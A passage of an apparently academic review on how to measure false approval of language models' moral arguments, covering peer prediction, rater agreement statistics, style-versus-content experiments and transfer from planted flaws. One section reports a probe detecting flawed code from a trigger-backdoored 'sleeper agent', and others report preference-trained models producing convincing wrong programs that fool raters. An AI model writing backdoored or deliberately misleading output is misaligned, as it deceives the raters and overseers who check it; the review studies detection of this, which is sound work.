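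The results by subject are discouraging for moral questions. Across topics in mathematics, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80. In the humanities it was 0.02, and for general knowledge it was −0.56. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method resists deception better in science and mathematics because people's prior beliefs differ less there. Prior beliefs probably differ more on contested moral questions than on most others.

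The method's results also depend on which other models are answering. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones when two or three of the four models were deceptive. With a much weaker predictor, honest models still scored higher when the four were evenly split, but results were mixed when three were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover groups that deceive together.

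If the same argument has persuaded all the raters, peer prediction rewards them for reporting their opinions honestly, so they don't need to collude. In the example above, a rater who alone sees through a persuasive argument loses 0.47 points for rejecting it and would have gained 0.09 for approving it. Peer prediction gives her a reason to be honest only if she expects other raters to see the flaw too.

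### Reliability is not accuracy

Researchers often report simpler agreement statistics, such as Cohen's kappa, instead of estimating error rates. Walter and Irwig warn that kappa depends on how common the thing being judged is. Two raters who each approve 90% of sound outputs and 10% of unsound ones, with independent errors, have a kappa of 0.64 if half of the outputs are sound but only 0.39 if nine-tenths are. The raters who all approved the same 20 persuasive outputs have a perfect kappa of 1.

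*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) makes a similar criticism of statistics borrowed from exam design. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged short science answers against ten-point checklists for which Zhu knew the correct marks. A common reliability coefficient, KR-20, was 0.522 for the model's judgments and 0.523 for the correct marks. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same as the model, so 0.52 does not measure the judge's reliability.

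The near match is partly a coincidence, since randomly scattered errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. In the simulations, which are stronger evidence, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.7%. Comparing the judge's marks with the correct ones showed, as KR-20 could not, that the judge gave credit for 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but almost never overlooked one that was there.

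Zhu concludes that any claim about a judge requires gold labels or varied phrasings of its instructions. Varying the phrasing tests only whether the judge's decisions depend on the wording, so measuring accuracy still requires gold labels.

Zhu's argument concerns one judge working under one set of instructions, so it doesn't refute Dawid and Skene. Using several raters adds information about how they differ from one another, which a single judge can't provide. But an error they all share remains as undetectable as a single judge's habitual error.

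Gold labels for some of the answers would make it possible to correct for a judge's errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses labeled answers to estimate a judge's error rates, then combines these with its approval rate to estimate the share of answers that are right. Halving the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones roughly doubles the margin of error, other things being equal. On one benchmark, the method would have needed fewer human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge with another model, even under ideal conditions, than having people check a sample of answers.

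### Truth, culture or taste

A latent class model finds whichever hidden division best explains why raters agree, and the researcher has to decide what that division represents. Hui and Walter could interpret theirs as the division between people with and without tuberculosis because laboratory cultures gave independent evidence of who had the disease. In a set of moral judgments, the division might be between sound and unsound arguments, between conclusions the raters' society accepts and rejects, or between answers the raters enjoy reading and answers they don't.

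Suppose seven raters think that a promise to a parent outweighs almost any inconvenience, and three don't. If they rate many arguments about such promises, the model will probably treat the majority's view as the hidden truth and estimate high error rates for the other three. If the raters came from several cultures, any remaining agreement would be less likely to come from a shared custom, but they could still share a prejudice. A panel drawn from several slaveholding societies might have agreed that arguments for slavery were sound, and a model that assumed its members were better than chance would have treated their agreement as the truth.

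Taste is easier to investigate, because the researcher can mix arguments with planted flaws into the ordinary outputs, matching their length and style, and see how the model classifies them. If it classifies most of them as "sound", the raters were probably responding to something other than the reasoning. If most are classified as "unsound", the classification depends at least partly on the quality of the inference, though not necessarily on whether the moral premises are true.

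## Whether high ratings reflect better reasoning or better style

Raters' taste may explain their high ratings as well as the pattern of agreement among them. In several experiments, people rated moral reasoning from language models at least as highly as human reasoning. Some researchers treat this as evidence that the models reason well. Others suspect that the raters were responding to fluent prose, in which case the high ratings would be a sign of false approval.

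### What the raters preferred

In a Turing test, people try to tell a machine's answers from a person's. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) first had 286 US adults compare the quality of the answers without knowing that a machine had written any of them. The raters read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an action was or wasn't wrong. Five of the actions broke moral rules, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five broke only social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers had picked the best student answers from a class of 68.

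For each pair, raters chose the better passage on ten qualities or said they had no preference. GPT-4 did better on seven of the ten, including intelligence, trustworthiness, fairness and how far raters agreed with the passage. GPT-4 and the student did not differ significantly on compassion, emotion or bias. Across the ten pairs, the average rater chose GPT-4 about three more times than the student on intelligence and about two more times on agreement.

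Only seven raters guessed that an AI system had written some of the passages. After the researchers told the raters this and asked which passages the AI had written, 80% of them were right more than half the time.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. However, GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns in the test, so the model could have learned from Appiah's own answers.

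Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, raised that concern and avoided it by using 20 columns published after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would imitate his style. Raters who scored one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful, with a difference of 0.11 points in GPT-4's favor on a seven-point scale (95% interval −0.26 to 0.48). Raters who saw both pieces side by side chose GPT-4's 57% of the time.

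Unlike the other two experiments, this one included experts, a group of academics and clergy. The 11 who made the side-by-side comparison chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but with so few people, the result is compatible with a true preference anywhere from about 34% to 75%.

All of these results come from older models. Meincke and colleagues published in March 2026 but collected the ratings above in the autumn of 2023. The exact percentages may no longer hold, but newer models probably write at least as fluently, so it still matters whether raters are responding to reasoning or style.

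### Preferring an answer is not a mistake

A rater who prefers GPT-4's passage hasn't falsely approved anything if the passage is right. In one of Aharoni and colleagues' pairs, both passages condemn a man who holds a passerby at gunpoint, hoping to get money for drugs. The student writes that he "robbed a hard-working person", although the description doesn't say that the passerby worked hard or that the man got any money. GPT-4's passage mentions the threat to the passerby's life and his right to safety. A rater could reasonably prefer GPT-4's passage for its content.

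A preference for one author over another can't give a false positive rate, because both passages may be sound or both unsound. The 57% preference for GPT-4 could occur in either case.

The qualities that raters like may also be real merits, so it would be wrong to count every effect of good writing as bias. A clear argument states its premises, so readers can check them, and balanced advice can help someone who ends up rejecting the recommendation. Wen and colleagues' rater caught the error in the original model's program because the code was clearly structured.

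A study of writing style should measure whether the writing helps raters tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Suppose raters approve 70% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones. Clearer writing might raise approval of sound arguments to 85% and lower approval of unsound ones to 25%, which would widen the gap between the two rates from 30 points to 60. More impressive writing might raise both rates, to 85% and 65%, and narrow the gap to 20 points. A study that tested only sound arguments would miss this difference, because their approval rises to 85% in both cases.

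There is still little evidence that high ratings reflect better reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people who read quickly might reject an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time, and that their average judgment isn't obviously more reliable than his. Meincke and colleagues' study included experts, but too few to settle this. Aharoni and colleagues doubt that their own results show moral intelligence. GPT-4 could distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, but they point out that criminal psychopaths can do this too.

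### The case for style

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that style explains their result. The original experiment did not rule this out. The researchers limited GPT-4 to 600 characters because its first answers were much longer than the students', but its passages still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. When raters later described how the two kinds of passage differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length.

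Those answers are about how raters recognized the computer, so they don't show why they preferred its passages. Aharoni and colleagues add that style and content are hard to separate, because readers use word choice to infer what a passage means. A longer passage can also contain more reasons.

Meincke and colleagues removed some of this difference by matching styles. If GPT-4 had won earlier comparisons only because readers preferred its usual style, imitating Appiah should have removed its advantage. Raters still chose its advice slightly more often than not. But the imitation may have been imperfect, and Appiah is a skilled writer, so copying him could have made weak advice more persuasive. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that raters judged substance and delivery together.

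#### Mature language from every model

Some evidence suggests that models can easily produce sophisticated moral language. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 13 models answer six dilemmas, including one about a broken promise. AI judges then sorted more than 600 answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stage is about avoiding punishment, the middle ones are about social expectations and rules, and the highest are about abstract principles such as universal rights.

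The judges put 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average stage of 5.17. If every model writes about dignity and rights, raters who reward this vocabulary will learn little about which model reasons better.

Kasat and colleagues go further and argue that training has taught models to sound morally mature without the development that normally produces such language in people, which they call "moral ventriloquism". Their main evidence is that a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage justifications for choices that fit lower stages better. This is weaker evidence than it seems because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and two people at the same stage can make opposite choices, so it isn't clear what makes a choice low-stage. Justifications and choices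 were also strongly associated across all the models.

The claim about training is weaker still. Kasat and colleagues admit that their argument may be circular, because preference training rewards much the same language that Kohlberg's highest stages describe. They respond that Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained mainly for coding, scored lower than its general-purpose counterparts. But they report an average stage of 5.33 for it, higher than GPT-4o (5.22) and the similarly sized Qwen3-32B (5.00). No people rated the answers, so the study also can't show that this kind of language leads raters to approve bad arguments.

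#### Suspecting a machine

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models. New participants read the answers, guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one, and said whether they agreed with its verdict and its justification. In dilemmas that involve causing harm directly, such as pushing a man off a bridge, participants agreed more with the newer model than with people. But they generally agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written.

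This could mean that people disagreed with answers because they suspected a machine had written them, or that they attributed answers they disliked to a machine. Meincke and colleagues' main experiment, with 642 people, can separate these explanations because it assigned the labels at random. People chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 53.7% of the time when the sources were hidden and 46.8% when they were shown. The texts were the same in both conditions, so neither their reasoning nor their style can explain the seven-point difference.

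Garcia and colleagues also tested style more directly by having GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors. They then showed the edited answers to new participants. In the dilemmas about direct harm, participants now agreed about equally with the model and with people. Garcia and colleagues think this probably shows that language quality affects whether people accept a moral judgment.

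The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The older model's lead in those dilemmas wasn't statistically significant before the rewriting, so there may have been no real lead to remove. Neither answer length nor typing errors predicted agreement in the original sets.

The newer model's lead may also be due to its verdicts. It was more reluctant than people to endorse direct harm, and half of the agreement score depended on its verdict. Participants who thought it was wrong to push the man would have agreed with the model more often even if they had ignored its prose and its reasons. A researcher can rule this out by comparing only answers that reach the same verdict.

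### Advice without an argument

If people accept a verdict because of the reasoning behind it, removing the reasoning should make them less likely to accept it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this with 1,269 people in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They reused two of ChatGPT's answers from their 2023 experiment, one for sacrificing one person to save others and one against it. Some participants read the full answer, and others read only the sentence containing the recommendation. All participants then judged whether to push the stranger in the bridge dilemma.

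| Named source and form of advice | Approved of pushing after advice for it | Approved of pushing after advice against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| "Moral advisor", with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| "Moral advisor", without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The arguments probably added little to the advice's influence. Averaged over the two named sources, advice with an argument had an effect about 6 points smaller than advice without one, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points. As in 2023, the researchers dropped people who couldn't identify the advisor and the advice, which may have exaggerated the advice's effect.

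Krügel and colleagues think that people welcome advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma, and that they may find reasons for their judgment afterward. If so, accepting a verdict is poor evidence that a rater has evaluated the argument for it. When ChatGPT gave people a recommendation without an argument, more than half of them would apparently have accepted either verdict.

However, the trolley problem may be an unusually bad test of how arguments affect readers. Almost anyone can see that five lives are more than one, or that pushing a man to his death uses him as a tool, so readers lose little when these reasons are left out. Readers can't supply the reasons for a news headline as easily, and Danry and colleagues found that explanations did add to the influence of deceptive labels on headlines. The care home case is probably somewhere in between, because the daughter knows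 about the promise and the danger but may not have thought about how to weigh them.

Arguments also seem to raise ratings even when they don't change verdicts. Among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, the average plausibility rating was 4.31 out of 6 with an argument and 3.49 without one. For the "moral advisor", it was 3.79 with an argument and 3.13 without. A developer who trained a model on ratings like these would reward it for adding arguments.

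These ratings could mean that people recognized good reasons in the arguments, or that they found the advice more plausible just because something that looked like an argument came with it. People who followed the advice also found the same text more plausible when they thought ChatGPT had written it, even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. This might be a selection effect, since people who doubt an advisor's authority may follow its advice only if they find it especially plausible.

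### Separating content from style

To find out why raters prefer a model's passages, a researcher could take a student's passage and a model's passage that reach the same verdict and swap their wording. She would produce four versions, one for each combination of reasons and wording, and show each rater only one. The table shows two possible results, with invented approval rates.

| Version | If wording explains the lead | If content explains the lead |
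|---|---|---|
| Student's reasons, student's wording | 50% | 50% |
| Student's reasons, model's wording | 68% | 52% |
| Model's reasons, student's wording | 52% | 68% |
| Model's reasons, model's wording | 70% | 70% |

Aharoni and colleagues used only the first and last kinds of passage. The model would have a 20-point lead whether raters preferred its reasoning or its style, and only ratings of the two mixed versions can distinguish between these explanations.

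The rewriting must not change the reasons, which is difficult to ensure if a language model does it. When a model improves a student's prose, it may also remove an unsupported claim or add a missing consideration. Experts should therefore list the reasons in each version without knowing how the researcher produced it, and she should discard any set in which versions meant to share the same reasons have different lists. She should also have all four versions rewritten, including the two that keep their original style, so that rewriting itself doesn't favor the two that combine one writer's reasons with the other's style. Matching the lengths is harder, because if the model gave four reasons and the student gave two, cutting the model's passage to the student's length could remove content.

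The researcher also needs many cases. Aharoni and colleagues had plenty of raters but only ten pairs of passages, and GPT-4 answered each question once. With another thousand raters, they would have measured people's opinions of those ten pairs more precisely, but they still would not have known whether ten other pairs would give the same result.

Even if content explained the model's whole lead, the model might not reason better. Its content includes the invented claim about life expectancy in care homes, and raters might prefer its passage because of that claim. To test whether the model's wording hides such mistakes, the researcher can plant the same flaw in each of the four versions and compare how well raters distinguish versions with the flaw from the same versions without it.

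Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. Garcia and colleagues changed the style of answers while trying to preserve their content, and Chen and colleagues did the same with emotional wording and fallacies. Krügel and colleagues removed the argument but kept the wording of the recommendation. None of them varied both content and style, so their results can't show how much each contributes to a model's lead.

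A smaller experiment could show whether raters respond to the reasons given for a verdict. One group would read only the verdict that the daughter may move her father into the care home. A second group would also read that he leaves the gas on when he is alone. A third would read the verdict and an irrelevant fact, that the home opened in 1987, in a sentence matched to the one about the gas in length and tone. If the irrelevant fact raised plausibility ratings as much as the relevant one, raters would be rewarding the appearance of an argument.

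## Whether results from known-answer material carry over to contested questions

Researchers can measure a false positive rate directly with planted flaws and settled cases, because they know which outputs are wrong. But they usually want to know how often people approve a model's own bad arguments on questions that nobody can settle. Defenders of these methods think raters make much the same mistakes in both situations, and critics doubt it.

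Neither method tests a model's own errors on a contested question. A researcher can plant a flaw in an argument about the care home, which is a contested question, but the error is artificial. When a model argues that someone who finds a wallet may keep the cash, the errors are its own but the question is easy.

How much has to carry over depends on the researcher's goal. If she wants to report that people approve 40% of bad moral arguments, the rate on known-answer material has to match the rate on contested questions. If she only wants to choose between two training methods, the one that causes more false approval on known-answer material just has to cause more on contested questions too.

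An example from data engineering shows that models can keep the same ranking from one set of tests to another even when their success rates change. *DataTrace* (2026) tested how well AI agents find the cause of a fault in a data pipeline, using planted faults and ten real incidents of almost completely different types. GPT-5 found the cause of 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the real ones, GPT-5 mini 19% and 45%, and GPT-4o mini 11% and 10%. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, though with three models this would happen by chance one time in six.

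### Shared habits

People probably read answers about ethics much as they read answers about other subjects. Someone who trusts a confident tone in an answer about a short story may also trust it in advice about a promise. Wen and colleagues expect their findings to extend beyond reading and programming because the same human weaknesses affect the ratings. Developers also often train one model on many kinds of prompts, so a misleading style that is rewarded in one subject can spread to others.

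Some evidence suggests that skill on questions with known answers carries over to heated topics. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen, 2024), 1,325 Finns rated 50 fallacious arguments, mixed with 20 strong ones, about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. People who scored higher on a test of scientific reasoning tended to give the fallacies lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.39 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one).

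### Convictions and adaptation

The Finnish results also support the critics. People who favored legal euthanasia gave higher ratings to fallacies for it (a correlation of 0.35) and lower ratings to fallacies against it (−0.47), even though they had been told to consider only the quality of the justifications. The other four topics showed the same pattern. Hardly anyone has a prior opinion about whether the Belphins in a science fiction story were robots, so an error rate measured on reading questions like that one leaves out the influence of prior opinions.

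Scientific reasoning also helped much more with some fallacies than with others. Its correlation with acceptance was −0.41 for fallacies against genetically modified food but only −0.02 for fallacies in favor of it. Perhaps people who understand science tend to support such food, and this support offsets their skill at spotting fallacies in its favor. These simple correlations can't confirm this, but they show that a rater's general ability is a poor guide to which bad arguments she will accept.

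Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that questionnaires about people's willingness to consider opposing evidence predict their performance on most reasoning tasks. But the questionnaires don't predict who avoids myside bias, the tendency to favor one's own position when evaluating arguments. A researcher who chooses raters for their good performance on neutral questions may therefore still get raters who excuse bad arguments for their own side.

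This objection applies less to planted flaws than to neutral reading questions, because a researcher can plant the flaws in arguments about euthanasia and record which side each rater is on. Adaptation is harder to deal with. Many of Wen and colleagues' programming raters first looked for code that would fail in unusual cases, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these mistakes. Its wrong programs could also pass all three to five of a rater's own tests, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. If the researchers had planted only list errors, the raters might have looked competent while missing the errors that the trained model still made.

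A model could also adapt to people who rate moral arguments. If raters treat the high-minded language that Kasat and colleagues studied as a sign of careful reasoning, a trained model will learn to include it in bad arguments as well as good ones. An experimenter who plants flaws in arguments without this language would then underestimate false approval.

### A detector that missed errors from training

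Wen and colleagues tested a related kind of transfer with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to score its outputs for signs of misbehavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the original probe in 2024 by comparing a model's internal activity when the answer to one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", was "yes" with its activity when the answer was "no". They used the difference to find flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that MacDiarmid and others had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt.

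The probe reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 99.3%. This means it would rate a randomly chosen flawed program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wen and colleagues replaced the simple contrast with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result. The probe still worked well on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on their own model after preference training. They conclude that methods for catching deliberately implanted errors may not catch errors that arise in training.

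The sleeper agent wrote flawed code when given a trigger, so the probe may have detected the trigger's effect on the model rather than anything about the code. An ordinary mistake may leave no comparable internal sign. The result is weaker evidence about human raters, who see a model's text and not its internal activity. But raters, too, may catch planted flaws through clues that natural errors lack, such as an argument's length.

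Chandna and colleagues think that much of the misleading behavior in Wen and colleagues' study came from an unrealistic setup and so counts as deliberately induced. If they are right, the probe failed to carry over from one kind of induced error to another, which still gives little reason to expect results from planted flaws to carry over to contested questions.

### When the outputs change but the judge doesn't

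*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027; released November 2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. It covers AI judges that decide whether AI agents have completed their tasks. Evaluators often measure a judge's error rates once, on a sample that people have labeled, and use those rates to correct its results for every agent. Ameur and colleagues argue that a judge's error rates "cannot in general be carried from one agent to another". Even if the judge treats identical outputs identically, its error rates can change because different agents produce different outputs.

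They derive the exact size of the resulting mistake. Suppose a judge approves a share $T_0$ of right outputs and $F_0$ of wrong ones in the labeled sample, but $T$ and $F$ for a new agent whose outputs are right with probability $p$. With enough data, the corrected estimate of $p$ will be too high by

$$\frac{p\,(T-T_0) + (1-p)(F-F_0)}{T_0-F_0}$$

Suppose raters approve 80% of sound moral arguments and 30% of those with planted flaws, and a researcher uses these rates to correct the ratings of two models. Model A's arguments are sound 70% of the time, and raters approve 30% of its unsound ones, so the correction gives the right answer, 70%. Model B's arguments are sound only 60% of the time, but its mistakes are subtler and raters approve half of its unsound arguments. The correction gives 76%, which wrongly ranks Model B above Model A.

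In Ameur and colleagues' partly simulated test with four agents, the correction was wrong by as much as 24.5 percentage points. Its 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. The researchers had given it the exact error rates for the labeled sample, so labeling more of the same outputs wouldn't have helped.

Ameur and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of agents that carry out tasks on websites. Three AI judges recognized 84 to 88% of successes among the shortest third of attempts but only 18 to 48% among the longest. They did not rerun that analysis, and they warn that it doesn't show length itself caused the drop.

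None of these experiments involved human raters or moral arguments. But the formula doesn't depend on who the judge is, and human error rates can vary with the outputs they judge. In Wen and colleagues' study, the false positive rate differed by 18 to 24 points between two versions of the same model.

Ameur and colleagues prefer to have people check a random sample of each agent's outputs, which kept the largest error below 0.3 points. That remedy isn't available for contested moral verdicts.

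A more modest approach is to estimate error rates separately for different kinds of output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this by grouping outputs by the judge's confidence. In the best cases, this reduced the average squared error by about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. But the method assumes that the labeled and unlabeled outputs come from the same model. A researcher studying moral arguments could measure false approval of each kind of planted flaw, then weight the results by how often the model makes each kind of error, but she would still have no way to count the model's mistaken moral premises.

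Results from planted errors may not carry over to natural ones even when the two are similar. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), artificial multiplication errors covered nearly all the mistakes a model made on its own, but training on the artificial errors still didn't teach models to correct themselves. The experiment tested learning, not rating, so it shows only that similar errors don't guarantee similar behavior.

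### Hiding the answer key

The most direct way to find out which substitute measures work is to test them on questions that have an answer key, with the key hidden from the people computing the measures.

1. Choose a subject with gold labels and give the labels to one team. A second team works without them. Long reading questions would suit this better than mathematics, because the model has to argue for its answers in ordinary language.
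2. Train several versions of a model from the same starting point. Use reward models with different weaknesses, and reward one version for correct answers. Give both the model and the reward model the whole text, to avoid the fault in the original reading experiment.
3. Have people rate ordinary outputs from before and after each training run, under the same conditions as Wen and colleagues' raters.
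4. The second team computes all five kinds of substitute measure before and after each run. Easy questions stand in for the settled moral cases.
5. The second team writes down how much it thinks false approval changed in each run.
6. The first team reveals the labels and calculates the true change in the false positive rate, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

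The table shows what the teams might find after four training runs. All the figures are invented changes in percentage points.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True false positive rate | +20 | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Acceptance of planted flaws | +9 | +5 | +1 | −4 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers to easy questions | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Answers that change with rewording | −8 | −6 | −7 | −8 |
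| Lower bound from opposite answers | +12 | +11 | +9 | +10 |
| Estimate from raters' agreement | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Here, tests with planted flaws understate the changes but rank the four runs correctly. A developer could use them to choose a training method, but not to report how often people approve errors. The bound from opposite answers rises in every run, so a team that checked only the first run would have thought the bound worked. The estimate from agreement moves in the wrong direction, possibly because more convincing errors led more raters to agree on them.

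Four runs would be too few for a real study. If all five measures were useless and unrelated to one another, there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one put the runs in the right order. With six runs, the chance falls below 1%.

The ratings would also take a lot of time. Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of human work for three comparisons. At 50 hours per comparison, six runs would take about 300 hours before anyone had computed a substitute measure. Each of Wen and colleagues' false positive rates came from only about 100 questions, and detecting a change of 10 points would require several times as many per run.

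### Partial tests

No published study appears to have carried out the whole test, but researchers have checked some measures separately. Qiu and colleagues checked peer prediction against answers they had set aside, and Zhang and Martinez did the same for statistical estimates of a judge's errors. Ameur and colleagues simulated three AI judges and estimated success rates from the judges' agreement alone. The average error grew from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' mistakes became more alike. When people checked a random 10% of the outputs instead, the average error stayed below 1 point.

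The closest partial test in ethics concerns consistency. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma 4, to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, compared them in pairs and received a reward for those it judged best. Before this training, the model chose the argument people preferred in 78.5% of the pairs on which it gave a stable answer, using a separate set of arguments that people had rated.

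After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous scenarios, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at choosing a fable's moral from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it judged both narrators not at fault in everyday conflicts about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3% before training). Anyone who relied on the consistency check alone would have concluded that the model's moral judgment had improved.

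The researchers measured consistency and accuracy on different questions, so the results don't show whether the verdicts that became stable were right or wrong. Choosing a fable's moral also partly tests reading comprehension. The researchers trained each version of the model only once, although two variations of the training produced the same overall pattern. Most importantly for false approval, no people rated the trained model's arguments.

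No study appears to have measured how often people approve a model's moral reasoning before and after preference training, either. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) compared models with and without training in moral reasoning, but an AI judge scored the reasoning, and the researchers had not checked its scores against human moral judgments.

The closest human study measured changes in political attitudes. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive issues, such as whether to ban fossil fuels. They first trained a model on conspiracy websites, mainly so it would stop refusing to write persuasive texts, then on persuasive arguments. The second stage modestly increased its influence. If attitude changes follow bell curves, a random reader of texts written after the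 second stage had about a 58% chance of changing more than a random reader of texts written after the first.

Preference training then added almost nothing (about 51%), even though it used pairs in which one argument had changed people's minds much more than the other. This is some evidence against a large effect of preference training on persuasion, but it comes from one small model after unusual training. Readers can also approve an argument without changing their attitude, so the experiment doesn't show how preference training affected false approval.

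In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. The study didn't measure how often people approved the false claims. But a researcher could ask raters to approve or reject similar arguments from a model before and after preference training, and count how often they accept arguments with false factual premises. The researcher wouldn't need to decide which side of the issue is right.

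### What a success would leave unproved

Suppose that planted flaws tracked the true false positive rate through ten training runs on reading questions. Critics could reply that errors in reading are much like planted flaws, since both involve misquotations and bad inferences. A moral argument can also fail because of a mistaken moral premise, and reading questions have no equivalent. Applying the result to ethics would therefore require assuming that success on reading questions carries over, which is the kind of assumption the test was supposed to examine.

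Repeating the test on factual questions that have reliable answers but provoke strong feelings, as ethics does, would weaken this objection. One such question is how many deaths nuclear accidents have caused. If planted flaws still tracked false approval on these questions, convictions alone would be a less plausible reason to distrust planted flaws. The results still wouldn't show how often raters accept mistaken moral premises, because checking that would require an answer key for the premises.

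Failure on known-answer material would be easier to interpret than success. If a measure failed to detect a large rise in false approval on questions where raters had no stake and every error could be checked, there would be little reason to rely on it for moral arguments.

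## Whether inconsistency is an error when several verdicts are defensible

A measure that tracks false approval perfectly on reading questions could still mislead on moral questions that have more than one acceptable answer. Consistency checks and reversed-verdict tests assume that at least one of two opposite verdicts is wrong. If both can be right, a model that tells the daughter to move her father and later tells her not to may have made no mistake, and the raters who approved each answer may not have made one either.

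In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel sets out the reasoning behind this assumption as a short proof. Suppose Anna believes a claim and Ben believes its denial. If the claim is true, Ben believes something untrue, and if it isn't, Anna does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. The two-sided bound applies the same reasoning to two groups of raters. Anyone who thinks Anna and Ben could both be faultless has to reject a step of the proof or deny that Anna and Ben contradict each other.

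### One verdict is right, though nobody can prove it

Realists accept the proof even for questions nobody can settle. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a similar view of hard court cases in *No Right Answer?* (1978). We don't know whether Richard III murdered the princes, but that doesn't mean there is no answer.

In *Objectivity and Truth* (1996), Dworkin made the same point about morality. Someone who finds the arguments about abortion equally strong on both sides can say that she is uncertain, but saying that there is no right answer is a further claim that needs its own moral support. A utilitarian, for example, thinks there is a right answer to whether Antigone should have buried her brother against the king's orders, even if nobody can work it out, so anyone who says there is none has to reject utilitarianism.

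Dworkin's argument only partly helps defenders of the bound. It shows that disagreement alone doesn't refute the assumption of a single right verdict, but Dworkin also thought that some comparisons have no right answer, such as whether Picasso or Beethoven was the greater genius. A researcher who relies on the assumption is still taking a moral position.

If the assumption holds, consistency checks and reversed-verdict tests detect false verdicts, but not necessarily carelessness. Kölbel describes a moderate realism on which two people can both weigh the evidence properly and still disagree, although one of them is wrong. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that moral realists can accept this. Kölbel finds the position puzzling, because someone whose evidence doesn't settle a question should arguably have withheld judgment. A researcher who takes that objection seriously could count confident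 approval on such questions as a separate fault and "unsure" as a good answer.

### Several verdicts are defensible

People who say that several verdicts on a case are defensible may mean that more than one act is permissible. Suppose someone can save either of two drowning people but not both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that few of us would say she does wrong no matter whom she saves. Her duty is to save one or the other, so a model that recommends saving the person on the left in one conversation and the person on the right in another has given acceptable advice both times.

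Pluralists may also mean that reasonable people can reach different verdicts on the same act, an idea associated with the political philosopher John Rawls. *Beyond Verdicts*, a review by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar published at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, uses this idea to criticize how researchers evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of the 69 papers it surveyed, 52 (75%) compared models' judgments with some form of ground truth, such as the opinions of experts or online workers. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict fell within an acceptable range. Snoswell and colleagues argue that moral ground truth is unattainable outside extreme cases.

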